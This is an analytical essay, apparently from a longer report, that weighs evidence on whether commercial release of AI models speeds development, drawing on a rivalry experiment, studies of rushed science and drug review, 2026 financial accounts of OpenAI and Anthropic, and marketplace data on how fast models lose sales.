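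The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onward, made by 338 participants in 172 pairs. On average, participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported none of them. They expected more Safe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both conditions. They also expected people's general appetite for risk to affect their choices, but participants who picked riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

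The researchers added the 10 percent condition months later, and participants in it chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. This result is hard to interpret because both the timing and the mix of participants differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the new condition, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. In regressions that adjust for nationality, sex, age and risk preference, the difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant.

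The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. Among participants who had played Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had played Unsafe, which is the difference between a 50 percent chance and about a 65 percent chance. The association is weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds are about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

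The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed. This association is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions, and barely (p = 0.048). After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no reliable effect of race position.

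The experiment is relevant to the rivalry channel, but it can't show that competition causes risk-taking, because the researchers never varied competition. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize for beating them. A test would need a comparison group that developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize. Even the copying result is only an association, since each choice depends on everything both players did earlier in the race.

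In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the winner, who lost money, whereas people worry that one AI developer's disaster would harm everyone. Participants might be more careful if their recklessness could hurt a stranger, or less careful if the stranger would bear most of the harm. The rules also let players avoid a setback by losing. In the researchers' analysis, a player with a 90 percent maximum risk and an Unsafe rival does well to stay half a step behind and let the rival take the gamble, but an AI company can't protect itself from a rival's catastrophe by coming second.

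If people copy their rivals, restraint may spread as well as recklessness, as Amodei hopes it will among AI companies. Participants were more likely to play Safe after a rival had played Safe. But they saw every choice immediately, with its label. AI companies see what their rivals release but much less of how carefully those rivals tested it, so they may copy haste more easily than caution.

### Hurried work in science and drug review

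Structural biology offers a better test of whether competition makes people rush. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive assigns each structure objective measures of quality, so economists can compare the quality of the work without judging the science.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, start from a scientist's choice of when to stop working on a protein structure. More time improves the structure but gives a rival more time to publish first. The most promising proteins attract the most scientists, so if this reasoning is right, scientists should finish those structures fastest and at the lowest quality. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each structure was before anyone had solved it, and found that the more promising structures drew more competition and that scientists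 finished them sooner and at lower quality.

Important proteins may be harder to work on, which could also explain the lower quality of that work. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty explained everything, these scientists' work on the promising proteins should have been equally poor. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that competition accounts for part of the loss in quality. The laboratory race lacks this kind of comparison. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive's founding in 1971.

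The reward behind this rush was moderate. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a discovery received 21 percent fewer citations. In the 2023 version, the beaten teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, and Hill and Stein concluded that these contests are not winner-take-all. The value of a lead in AI is still unknown, but the biologists' case suggests that a moderate reward for being first can be enough to change how people work.

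These results support the third link of the objection, that competitors hurry one another, and the fifth, that they finish before the work is ready. However, they provide little evidence about incremental release. The biologists hurried because they feared that someone else would publish first, and publication largely settled the race for each protein, whereas an AI release can start another round of competition. A poor protein structure also usually does limited harm, since another laboratory can solve it again.

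People also cut corners when they face a deadline rather than a rival. In the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began working to deadlines for decisions on new drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising decisions on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

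Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one dosage form.

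FDA staff argued that the study contained errors about individual drugs and that the association no longer held once they had corrected them. Carpenter and colleagues defended their conclusion. Because safety withdrawals are rare, moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the result a great deal. The 95 percent confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to a very large one. The deadline also may not have caused the association. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and still be arguing about the worrying ones when the deadline arrives, in which case the drugs approved near the deadline would have had more problems anyway.

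If the finding is right, it bears on the fifth link, because a fixed date can push a product out before its reviewers have finished checking it. It doesn't show whether competition sets the date. The deadline put pressure on a public regulator after the manufacturer had run clinical trials, and the manufacturer could not sell the drug until the regulator approved it. American law doesn't require a frontier developer to get comparable approval before selling a model. The nearest equivalent to the FDA's reviewers is probably a company's own safety team working towards a launch date, and that team has less power to refuse. Deadline pressure could therefore do more harm in AI than in medicine, though a drug study can't establish that.

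### Selling first and repairing later

Defenders of incremental release can accept that products released early have more faults and still argue that early release is better, because the seller can repair them while people use them. Software companies have worked this way for decades. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) gives a theoretical model of when this makes sense.

The model depends on how the cost of repairs changes with the number of customers. For illustration, suppose a software company spends $2 million developing a patch. Sending out another copy costs almost nothing, so the patch costs $200 per customer with 10,000 customers and 20 cents with 10 million. A carmaker that has to replace a $100 part pays $100 for every car, however many it has sold. The software company therefore has a reason to release early with more bugs, build a large market and patch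 later. A company that is better at patching can release even earlier.

In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Customers benefit from having the program sooner, and some value a program with bugs much more than no program.

In the 2003 working paper, Arora and colleagues added a competitor to their model. The company whose product offers customers more value then releases it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invests more in patching. The earlier release is what the objection predicts, but customers get the product sooner and better support afterwards. Counting only the bugs at launch would therefore give the wrong answer about which company served its customers better.

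Competition may also speed up repairs. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared how long different software vendors took to patch security flaws they shared. Vendors patched sooner when more of their rivals had the same flaw, and the presence of affected vendors in other markets also had an effect. This counts in favour of commercial release of AI, although these flaws had already been identified and software engineers knew how to fix them.

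The case for selling a program first and fixing it later depends on the harm being reversible. Suppose a million customers each gain $20 from getting a program six months early and lose $3 to bugs before the patch arrives. Early release leaves them $17 million better off. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a fault does $50 billion of damage before anyone can patch it, the expected loss from that fault is $50 million, which outweighs the gain. The seller may still release early, because it would be unlikely to pay for damage on that scale.

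AI models cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot that gives bad travel advice fits the software model well, since the developer can retrain it and most customers have lost little. A model that helps someone build a weapon, or that breaks into other companies' computers, may do its damage before the developer notices the fault. Developers of open-weight models also can't patch the copies already in use, because they have given up control over them.

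Arora and colleagues' model therefore bears on the fifth link. It explains why even a perfectly rational developer would ship with known or suspected faults that it intended to fix. It also explains why this can be a good policy for the current AI model but a bad one for a later, more dangerous model. The patch is cheap in both cases, but the later model can do more damage before it is patched.

### Whether more money leads to more research

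The studies discussed so far concern rivalry and haste, but the funding channel depends on whether companies do more research when they have more money.

American research and development (R&D) boomed in the 1990s, and Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, tested how much of the boom was due to finance. High-tech companies paid for R&D largely from cash flow, the money their business brought in, and from selling new shares, both of which fluctuate widely. The economists estimated how R&D spending at individual companies moved with each source, and found significant effects for young companies but not for mature ones. The effects among young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom.

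For AI, this suggests that the funding channel should be stronger at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are young and depend on outside investors, than at Google or Meta, which can pay for research out of established businesses. An extra billion dollars from a successful release might therefore change some developers' plans much more than others'.

Such studies are hard to interpret because good prospects can increase both a company's funds and its research. A company with a promising technology sells more, finds it easier to sell shares and has more reason to invest, so funding and research can rise together even if a lack of money never held research back. *Do Financing Constraints Matter for R&D?* (Brown, Martinsson and Petersen, 2010) describes the evidence across studies as decidedly mixed. It cites a study of American companies whose mandatory pension contributions reduced their cash for reasons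 unconnected with research. This was a cleaner test than most, and R&D didn't respond to the loss of cash, which is evidence against the funding channel.

Brown, Martinsson and Petersen argue that earlier studies missed the effect because companies try to keep research steady. Dismissing researchers and hiring them again is costly, so companies build up cash in good years and spend it in bad ones. Their study covers companies in sixteen European countries from 1995 to 2007. They found almost no link between cash flow and R&D until they also accounted for new shares and changes in cash reserves. The link then became substantial, especially at younger and smaller companies. R&D spending also rose as companies ran down their reserves, while borrowing made no important difference. They see no single explanation for the whole pattern other than a shortage of finance.

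If companies smooth their spending in this way, a successful AI release might not affect research budgets for a year or more. Someone who looked only at spending right after the launch could easily miss the effect.

The evidence from the 1990s may overstate how much AI companies depend on sales and share prices. Lenders in the 1990s avoided funding research partly because it gave them nothing to seize if the company failed. AI development needs huge amounts of computing equipment, which can serve as collateral, so AI companies may be able to borrow where the companies of the 1990s could not.

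The other weakness matters more for the argument about release. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen's result is about money from any source, and a company can raise a great deal by issuing shares before it has much to sell. Investors in the 1990s backed many technology companies for what they might do later. If AI investors are equally willing to do this, more money would still mean faster development, but stopping releases would not necessarily cut off the money.

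## What company accounts show about who pays for larger models

The funding channel should be strongest at young companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and financial records for both became public in 2026. Anthropic published its records in an S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the American public. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 leaked in June.

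### How much of the cost sales covered

Anthropic reported its third-quarter results on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Anthropic figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron saw the audited documents, and the Financial Times verified them independently.

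| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating result | Share of costs that sales covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 12.5 | −8.8 | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | −20.9 | 38% |
| Anthropic, first quarter 2026 | 4.7 | 6.4 | −1.7 | 74% |
| Anthropic, second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | 10.6 | +1.0 | 109% |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | −0.6 | 97% |

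(The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.)

In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic roughly broke even over the first nine months of 2026, with revenue of $33.2 billion and costs of $34.5 billion.

The comparison is between different years as well as different companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion, so its 2025 accounts might look more like OpenAI's. The two companies also treat sales through cloud partners differently, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Anthropic books the full price as revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the partner a share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the price and didn't pay for the compute. If Anthropic's method had added, say, $5 billion to both OpenAI's revenue and its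 costs, sales would have covered 46 percent of the total instead of 38, which would narrow the gap between the companies but not close it.

None of these results measures cash. Anthropic's third-quarter costs include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, and without them the quarter would have shown a profit of about $1.4 billion. The net losses are even less informative. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's $38.5 billion loss for 2025 likewise includes a $41.6 billion charge from its conversion to a for-profit company, partly offset by other adjustments.

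### Which bills the customers paid

How much of OpenAI's research its customers paid for depends on which expenses one deducts from revenue first. In 2025, after the cost of revenue (the $7.5 billion OpenAI spent to deliver its products), $5.6 billion remained from sales, enough to cover 29 percent of the $19.2 billion it spent on research and development. But OpenAI also spent $7.3 billion on marketing and administration. If one deducts that first as well, nothing remained for research, and investors paid for all of it. Even before that deduction, the amount remaining grew by $4.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, while research spending grew by $11.4 billion.

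Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and used less than a third of that to serve customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) calculates from Anthropic's IPO filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent, or about $2.4 billion. At least $6.5 billion therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic's sales revenue was enough to pay all its other costs and about nine tenths of that $6.5 billion.

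So by 2026, the funding channel was working in its simplest form at Anthropic, with customers' cash paying for research. At OpenAI a year earlier, customers' cash paid for little research, if any.

Much of the new revenue came from existing customers who spent more. Rijo cites a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. This fits the objection's claim that better models bring in the money to build still better ones, though customers may also simply have found more uses for the models they had.

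### From sales to investment and long contracts

Sales can also pay for development indirectly, by making investors more willing to buy shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its revenue rose by 144 percent that quarter. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from November 17, would have raised at most $74 billion, with all shares sold at the top of the price range and the underwriters taking every optional extra share.

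Together the two sales raised about $146 billion in roughly six months. Anthropic had operating losses of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, so it was raising money to expand rather than to stay in business.

Investors funded OpenAI long before its sales covered its costs. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports that the company raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. That was about 65 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were mostly paying for future sales. Existing sales probably helped to convince them. Revenue had more than tripled in a year, and *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had beaten the company's own target. But, as with the companies of the 1990s, good prospects may have attracted both customers and investors, and some investors would have put money in even without the customers.

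A third use of revenue is to help AI companies secure long contracts for compute. A cloud company that builds data centers for one tenant needs to believe the tenant can pay for many years, and revenue is the best evidence of that. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of the filing. OpenAI has committed about $600 billion to infrastructure by 2030, according to 杨.

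Anthropic has a strong reason to sign multi-year compute contracts, because short-term compute costs significantly more. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, of which $5.0 billion went to short-term compute. The total equaled 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter.

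The contracts then create a need for more sales. If Anthropic paid the $895.4 billion evenly over twenty years, it would owe about $45 billion a year, slightly more than it was spending on compute in the third quarter, when the rate was $40 billion a year. The payments may well be uneven. A developer that signs such a contract when sales are strong still owes the money if it later delays a model because of a warning, which makes the delay more expensive.

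Anthropic could still afford to delay a model. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock market sale. That would cover its third-quarter costs for about two years with no revenue. Holding back one model for six months would cost it only some of its sales, since its older models would stay on the market. However, lenders and investors might become less generous if sales fell, and the payments due under its contracts could grow well before the delay ended.

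### Developers with older businesses

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates developers' compute in use at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimates show no clear advantage for developers that depend on AI sales for revenue.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (thousands of H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
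|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 |

Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, and almost certainly had enough to compete at the frontier. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each parent company divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

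Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, how much the parent companies planned in capital spending for the year: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count. Spending by the largest cloud companies had already quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

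*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that even with their advertising revenue, they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Their older businesses still make it easier for them to borrow and to wait for a return on their spending. If every developer stopped selling access to new models, Google could probably continue its research for years, while OpenAI would soon have to persuade investors to replace the lost revenue.

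But the budgets of the large technology companies depend partly on AI sales. Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centers partly to rent them to AI developers, and OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. Anthropic's contract with Google means that Claude's customers help pay for the infrastructure of one of Claude's main competitors. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A successful release can therefore increase the whole industry's computing capacity as well as the developer's own.

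### How much speed the money buys

More money speeds up AI development only if developers can turn it into capability. Little of the spending goes to much larger training runs, the obvious way to do this.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days using all the chips Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025, assuming that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak.

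Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers need compute to find better methods. They have to test many ideas, often at considerable scale, and most fail. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

The final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. (The leaked accounts show OpenAI paying Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, so the projection was fairly close.) Epoch AI also thought that market pressure had discouraged OpenAI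 from spending the time and compute needed to scale up GPT-5's training further. If so, competition hurried the release but made the final training run smaller.

Sales revenue therefore pays for experiments more than for larger models, and its effect on the speed of development depends on how much additional experiments speed up research. If they help less than Gan assumes, extra revenue speeds up development less than one would expect from the accounts. They could help more if AI systems become better at running experiments.

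The supply of chips may also limit developers more than money does. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. *The Epoch Brief* adds that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. When chips are short, a developer with an extra billion dollars may outbid another, with little effect at first on the speed of the industry as a whole. Over several years, though, high prices give chipmakers and data-center builders a reason to expand.

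Investors may be generous because sales are growing, so easy financing also doesn't prove that sales don't matter. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traces the company's spending from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026. Investors probably wouldn't have paid for all of that growth with no sign of customers.

### Customers use chips that researchers want

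Selling a model also leaves fewer chips for research, because chips that are serving customers can't run experiments. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and the company states that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. If a developer stopped serving customers, its researchers could use those chips immediately.

The cost of serving models relative to revenue differs between companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned at least $6.70 for each dollar of compute used to serve paying customers. Some of that went to staff and partners, but much was left to buy chips for research. OpenAI's margin in 2025 was much thinner. For the five months in which GPT-5 was its flagship, Epoch AI estimated revenue of $6 billion across all OpenAI products and inference compute of $4 billion, before other costs such as staff. Epoch AI's chip-user estimates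 also indicate that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference, so serving customers and free users took up a lot of capacity that researchers could have used.

Gan's formula for arrival dates makes it possible to set the two effects against each other. Suppose that a developer in the baseline stops serving customers at the start of the takeoff. Its researchers may gain the customers' 45 percent, which raises their share from 50 to 95 percent. But its compute may also grow more slowly without the sales. The formula then gives these lengths for the takeoff:

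| Growth of compute | Researchers keep 50% of compute | Researchers also get customers' 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 14.6 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22.5 months | 17.6 months |
| Stops growing | 31.7 months | 23 months |

If investors replaced all the lost sales revenue, ending service to customers would speed up the takeoff by more than three months. If compute doubled every twelve months instead of every six, the slower growth would almost cancel that gain. In this calculation, ending service to customers slows development only if the doubling time exceeds about 13 months, and even a complete halt in compute growth adds only five months.

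These outcomes rest on one set of assumptions and depend heavily on the returns to compute. Anthropic's paying customers used a much smaller share of its compute than Gan's 45 percent, so its researchers would gain less from taking over the chips that serve customers, and losing sales would be more likely to slow the company down. Still, the calculation shows that a large contribution from customers in a company's accounts doesn't necessarily mean that releases speed up development by the same proportion.

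### Paying for safety with customers' compute

A developer could also take chips from customers and give them to safety researchers. In Gan's paper on dividing compute, a regulator wants one developer to do more safety research and can take the compute from customers or from capability research. In the main comparison, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

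In the simplest plan, customers' share of compute falls from 45 to 35 percent, safety research rises from 5 to 15 percent, and capability research stays at 50 percent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The regulator can lower it to 51 percent, with the same loss to customers, by concentrating the safety work at the beginning. In that plan, safety research gets more than a third of compute at first, and its share falls back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint.

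Early safety work protects more of the takeoff. Customers also give up less for it, because at the start the developer has fewer chips and its models are less useful. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

No model arrives later under this plan, so the time to danger stays the same. The whole benefit comes from safety researchers learning faster, which would shorten the response time. A critic of incremental release who assumes that safety requires slower capability research would miss this possibility.

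Taking the compute from capability research would also give safety researchers more time, but customers would wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up after the takeoff. In the baseline, Gan finds that the compute should come from customers if they could use all of those chips, and from both customers and capability research if customers could use none. When capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, it becomes the better source in either case, because a small cut then causes very little delay.

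According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which is above that limit. Gan concludes from those figures that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. The 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be lower than 64 percent. Safety's share is small. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

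The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on leaving out the funding channel, which Gan's race model also omits. A real developer that cut its service by a third would lose revenue and perhaps investors, so it could buy fewer chips. That could slow its capability research, which might lower the risk further, but it would also leave less compute for safety.

Gan also assumes that half of baseline safety learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns by studying its deployed models. This assumption favours release, and Gan's model doesn't reduce that learning when customers use the deployed models less. If the developer learned less from less use, taking compute from customers would bring a smaller gain.

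### What investors would have paid without releases

Company accounts can't show how much less money would have come in if developers had kept their models to themselves.

OpenAI's accounts suggest that revenue from incremental release could speed up development only slightly, at least at an early stage. Investors paid for most of the company's development in 2024 and 2025, betting that AI would earn far more in the distant future than it does now. Some would presumably have invested after a private demonstration, and a few developers have raised money without a product. Google's research budget shows that a developer can also reach the frontier with money from another business.

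Anthropic's customers, by contrast, were paying for nearly all of its costs by 2026, and its revenue was supporting contracts far larger than any sum investors had yet given it. A demonstration might raise a few billion dollars, but it seems unlikely to persuade cloud companies to accept $895 billion in promises from a company with no sales. The funding channel has probably become more important as the sums have grown.

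A good test would need a developer that lost revenue for a reason unrelated to the quality of its technology, like the companies whose pension payments reduced their cash in the study Brown and colleagues cite. If the developer cut its research soon afterwards, that would be evidence that sales had been paying for faster development, unless investors had replaced the money. Anthropic's public accounts will make such a loss easier to notice, but the developer would also have to reveal how it divided its compute between research and customers before and after the loss, since it could protect research by serving fewer customers.

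## What sales data show about the pressure to release often

Customers paid most of Anthropic's costs in 2026, but they can switch to a rival's newer model. The faster they switch, the more a developer loses by holding back its next model until a correction is ready. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how fast customers switch, using weekly sales of AI models from 2024 to 2026.

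### How quickly a model loses its market

The sales took place on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Buyers pay the developer's list price plus a small fee, and they can switch models by changing one line of code. Zhang and colleagues took usage figures mainly from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings and multiplied them by list prices to estimate revenue. They matched the sales to benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and placed the models on a single capability scale. The combined data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers.

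A version here means one particular trained model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It works as well a year after release as it did on the first day, so if its share of sales falls, buyers have probably found something they prefer. Older versions sometimes run more slowly or on fewer machines, but adjusting for this barely changes the results.

Zhang and colleagues count a version as "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth on sale in the week it launched. In an earlier study of the same marketplace, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin found that usage of a new version jumps and then settles within a few weeks. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the decline from four weeks after launch. Twelve weeks later, the median frontier version had lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue. It had lost three quarters after 20 weeks and about 96 percent after a year. The study's other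 measures show a first-year loss of between 91 and 97 percent.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar turnover. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February 2025.

Developers defend their sales by releasing newer versions, and rarely by cutting prices. The list price of a typical closed model changes in fewer than 5 percent of months. One reason may be that, in Zhang and colleagues' main estimate, a 10 percent price cut would increase use by only about 7 percent, so revenue would fall. They think this estimate is probably too low, and their other estimates are up to about three times as high.

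### Where the lost share goes

It is hard to show that rivals' releases cause the decline. An older version loses about 23 percent of its share on average in the four weeks after a rival releases a comparable model, and about 21 percent in the few four-week periods without such a release. New models arrive so often, more than one every two weeks for a leading version, that there are almost no periods without a release to use as a comparison.

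Zhang and colleagues worked out who gained the share that each version lost. They took a reference group of versions that were at least 26 weeks old and had not changed in price, and assumed that the group's appeal to buyers stayed constant. If the group's combined share falls by 5 percent in a week, they attribute the loss to the alternatives becoming more attractive and divide it among the versions that gained. For the 28 frontier versions still on sale about a year after launch, newer versions from rivals took 84 percent of the lost share and the developer's own newer versions took 14 percent.

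The estimate depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Part of the loss taken by newer rival versions |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 84% |
| Reference versions at least 12 to 45 weeks old | 76–90% |
| Reference versions at least 52 weeks old | 53% |
| "Frontier" means the top tenth of that week's new arrivals | 68% |
| Buyers tend to stay with the same developer | 79% |

If buyers tend to stay with the same developer, the developer's own newer versions account for 36 percent instead of 14. The total exceeds 100 percent because, on that assumption, the older version also became somewhat more attractive, which offset part of its loss. The sample is also small, with only 28 versions, and resampling them gives a 95 percent interval from 63 percent upward for the rivals' part.

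Demirer and colleagues' case studies seem to point the other way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took usage almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained many users without any visible loss to the other leading models. Demirer and colleagues concluded that these two had expanded the market.

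Most of the conflict probably comes from the difference between usage and share. Suppose a version handles 100 of the 1,000 tasks that customers send to a marketplace each day. A rival's new model then attracts another 1,000 tasks a day that customers had not used AI for before. The older version still handles 100 tasks, but its share has fallen from 10 percent to 5, and Zhang and colleagues' method attributes that loss to the rival.

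The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year was earning only 8 percent less than shortly after launch. Its share of revenue fell sharply because almost all of the growth had gone to newer models. So a developer that delays a release mainly gives up growth, at least while the market is expanding this fast. That may still be hard to accept if the developer needs the growth to pay for compute it has already contracted to buy.

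### What a halt would cost one developer

In the study's model of demand, the rate at which an unchanged product loses share is

rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how sensitive buyers are to capability, s is the product's own share, and g is how fast rivals' capability grows. The factor (1 − s) is included because a seller with a larger share loses a smaller fraction of its customers when rivals improve. The study estimates θ at 2.74, so a lead of one standard deviation on the capability scale multiplies a version's share by about 15. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year.

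The result is in log points, where a loss of x log points leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the original. The formula gives 2.78 log points a year for a single frontier version, whose own share is typically small. Zhang and colleagues' separate accounting of who gained share gives 2.56, so the formula is fairly accurate.

It can also illustrate what would happen to a whole developer that stopped releasing. The study treats the market as three equal leading developers with 27 percent each, and the remaining 19 percent going to alternatives such as open-weight models. One of the three would lose 2.74 × 0.73 × 1.03, or about 2.1 log points a year, if the other two kept pace with the frontier. At that rate, a halt would have these effects:

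| Length of halt | Part of the starting share that remains | Share of the market, starting from 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 23% |
| 3 months | 60% | 16% |
| 6 months | 36% | 10% |
| 12 months | 13% | 3% |

A developer that paused for six months to do safety work would thus keep roughly a third of its share, or slightly less, because the rate of loss rises as the share shrinks. Nobody has observed a leading developer do this, and the calculation assumes that the developer sells only to buyers who switch as readily as those on OpenRouter.

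The effect on revenue depends on how fast the market grows. If the market kept growing twelvefold a year, the developer would earn about a quarter more at the end of the six months than at the beginning, despite having lost most of its market share. If the market grew threefold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's total revenue grew in the figures Zhang and colleagues use, the developer would earn 38 percent less.

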